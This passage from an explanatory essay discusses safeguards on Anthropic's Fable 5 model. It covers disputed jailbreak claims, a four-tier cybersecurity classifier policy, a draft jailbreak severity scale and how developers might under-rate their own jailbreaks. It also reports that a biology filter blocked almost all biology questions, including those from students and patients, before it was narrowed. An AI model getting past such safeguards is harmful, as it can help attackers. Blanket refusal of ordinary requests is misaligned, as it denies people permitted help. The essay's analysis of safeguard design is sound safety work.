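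Other people claimed to have broken Fable 5 more thoroughly. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that a person known as Pliny the Liberator said he had bypassed the safeguards on hacking and chemistry. According to Kovacs in the trade publication SecurityWeek, Anthropic examined his examples and concluded that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already in public sources. No independent test has settled the dispute. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model, and FAR.AI's automated search did not find one either. But at launch, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

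### Four categories of hacking request

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
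| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, writing secure code, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow |

The request in the Amazon report appears to belong in the last row, since the researchers asked for repairs, but the reply belongs mostly in the third row, because other models could find the same flaws. A classifier that judges only the request will treat the exchange differently from one that also judges the reply.

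The boundary between high-risk and low-risk searches for flaws also changes over time. Finding a particular flaw is high-risk while only Fable 5 can do it, but becomes low-risk once other widely available models can too. Anthropic therefore has to revise its categories when competitors release better models, even if neither Fable 5 nor the requests have changed. A list of forbidden chemicals needs far less revision.

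### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute over the Amazon report was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to decide. Anthropic therefore proposed a scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale, which Anthropic calls an early draft, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

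A reviewer scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The sum of these scores sets the jailbreak's level. Reviewers may raise that level, for example when a single output reveals a severe unknown flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it.

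A jailbreak that scores zero for going beyond existing tools is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad, easy or well known it is. The technique in the Amazon report would get this rating if Anthropic's tests on weaker models are right. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before any other tool could do so would have been serious at the time, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

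The scale treats universality as a matter of degree, so a narrow jailbreak can still be severe. This partly answers Simon Willison's objection that focusing on universal jailbreaks ignores partial ones. The scale also suits hacking better than a count of the questions a jailbreak unlocks, because one good answer may be enough for an attack.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense for judging the harm it adds, but the test could mislead if every company uses it. Suppose three companies' models can all find a certain type of flaw, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks this ability. Each company could rate its own jailbreak zero because the other two models offer the same ability, and none would have a reason to fix its jailbreak first. The score also depends on who assigns it, because the draft relies heavily on a judgment about what attackers already have, and a developer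 has an interest in a low score for its own product.

Anthropic also opened a HackerOne program for reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 and said it would monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreak as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

### Redrawing the category after release

Fable 5 also launched with a biology filter, which blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. Anthropic had judged that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help. A category this wide includes questions from students, patients and doctors, so it lacks the rarity and distinctness that made chemical weapons comparatively easy to filter. As models become more capable, more of the science around a weapon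 becomes worth withholding, so the forbidden category includes more ordinary work.

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new synthetic data. In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. People can now use Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results or study biology. The filter still blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so the model remains unsuitable for most professional research.

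Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but it gives no figures for how well the classifier resists jailbreaks. In the bell-curve calculation, an operator can reduce false alarms by separating harmless and dangerous requests better, which doesn't increase missed attacks, or by raising the threshold, which does. Rewriting the rules should improve the separation, as it did in Sharma and colleagues' experiments with harmless categories, but without a robustness test we can't tell whether some of the 85% reduction came from a higher threshold.

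For requests that remain ambiguous, both companies are turning to user verification. Anthropic has a verification program for life scientists, and OpenAI has separate programs for security specialists and biology organizations. OpenAI's programs relax some restrictions for verified users but keep the monitoring and never permit the most dangerous kinds of help. Verification gives the provider information about a user's purpose that the text of a request cannot, but it does not help the many legitimate users who have no institution to vouch for them.

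Anthropic also changed the cybersecurity filter. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the safeguards on the model's September 2026 update block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Part of this reduction comes from Anthropic narrowing the forbidden category, so that users may now search for software flaws but not develop exploits for them. Under the new rule, most of what the Amazon researchers got from Fable 5 in June would be permitted, and only the demonstration of an exploit would still be forbidden.
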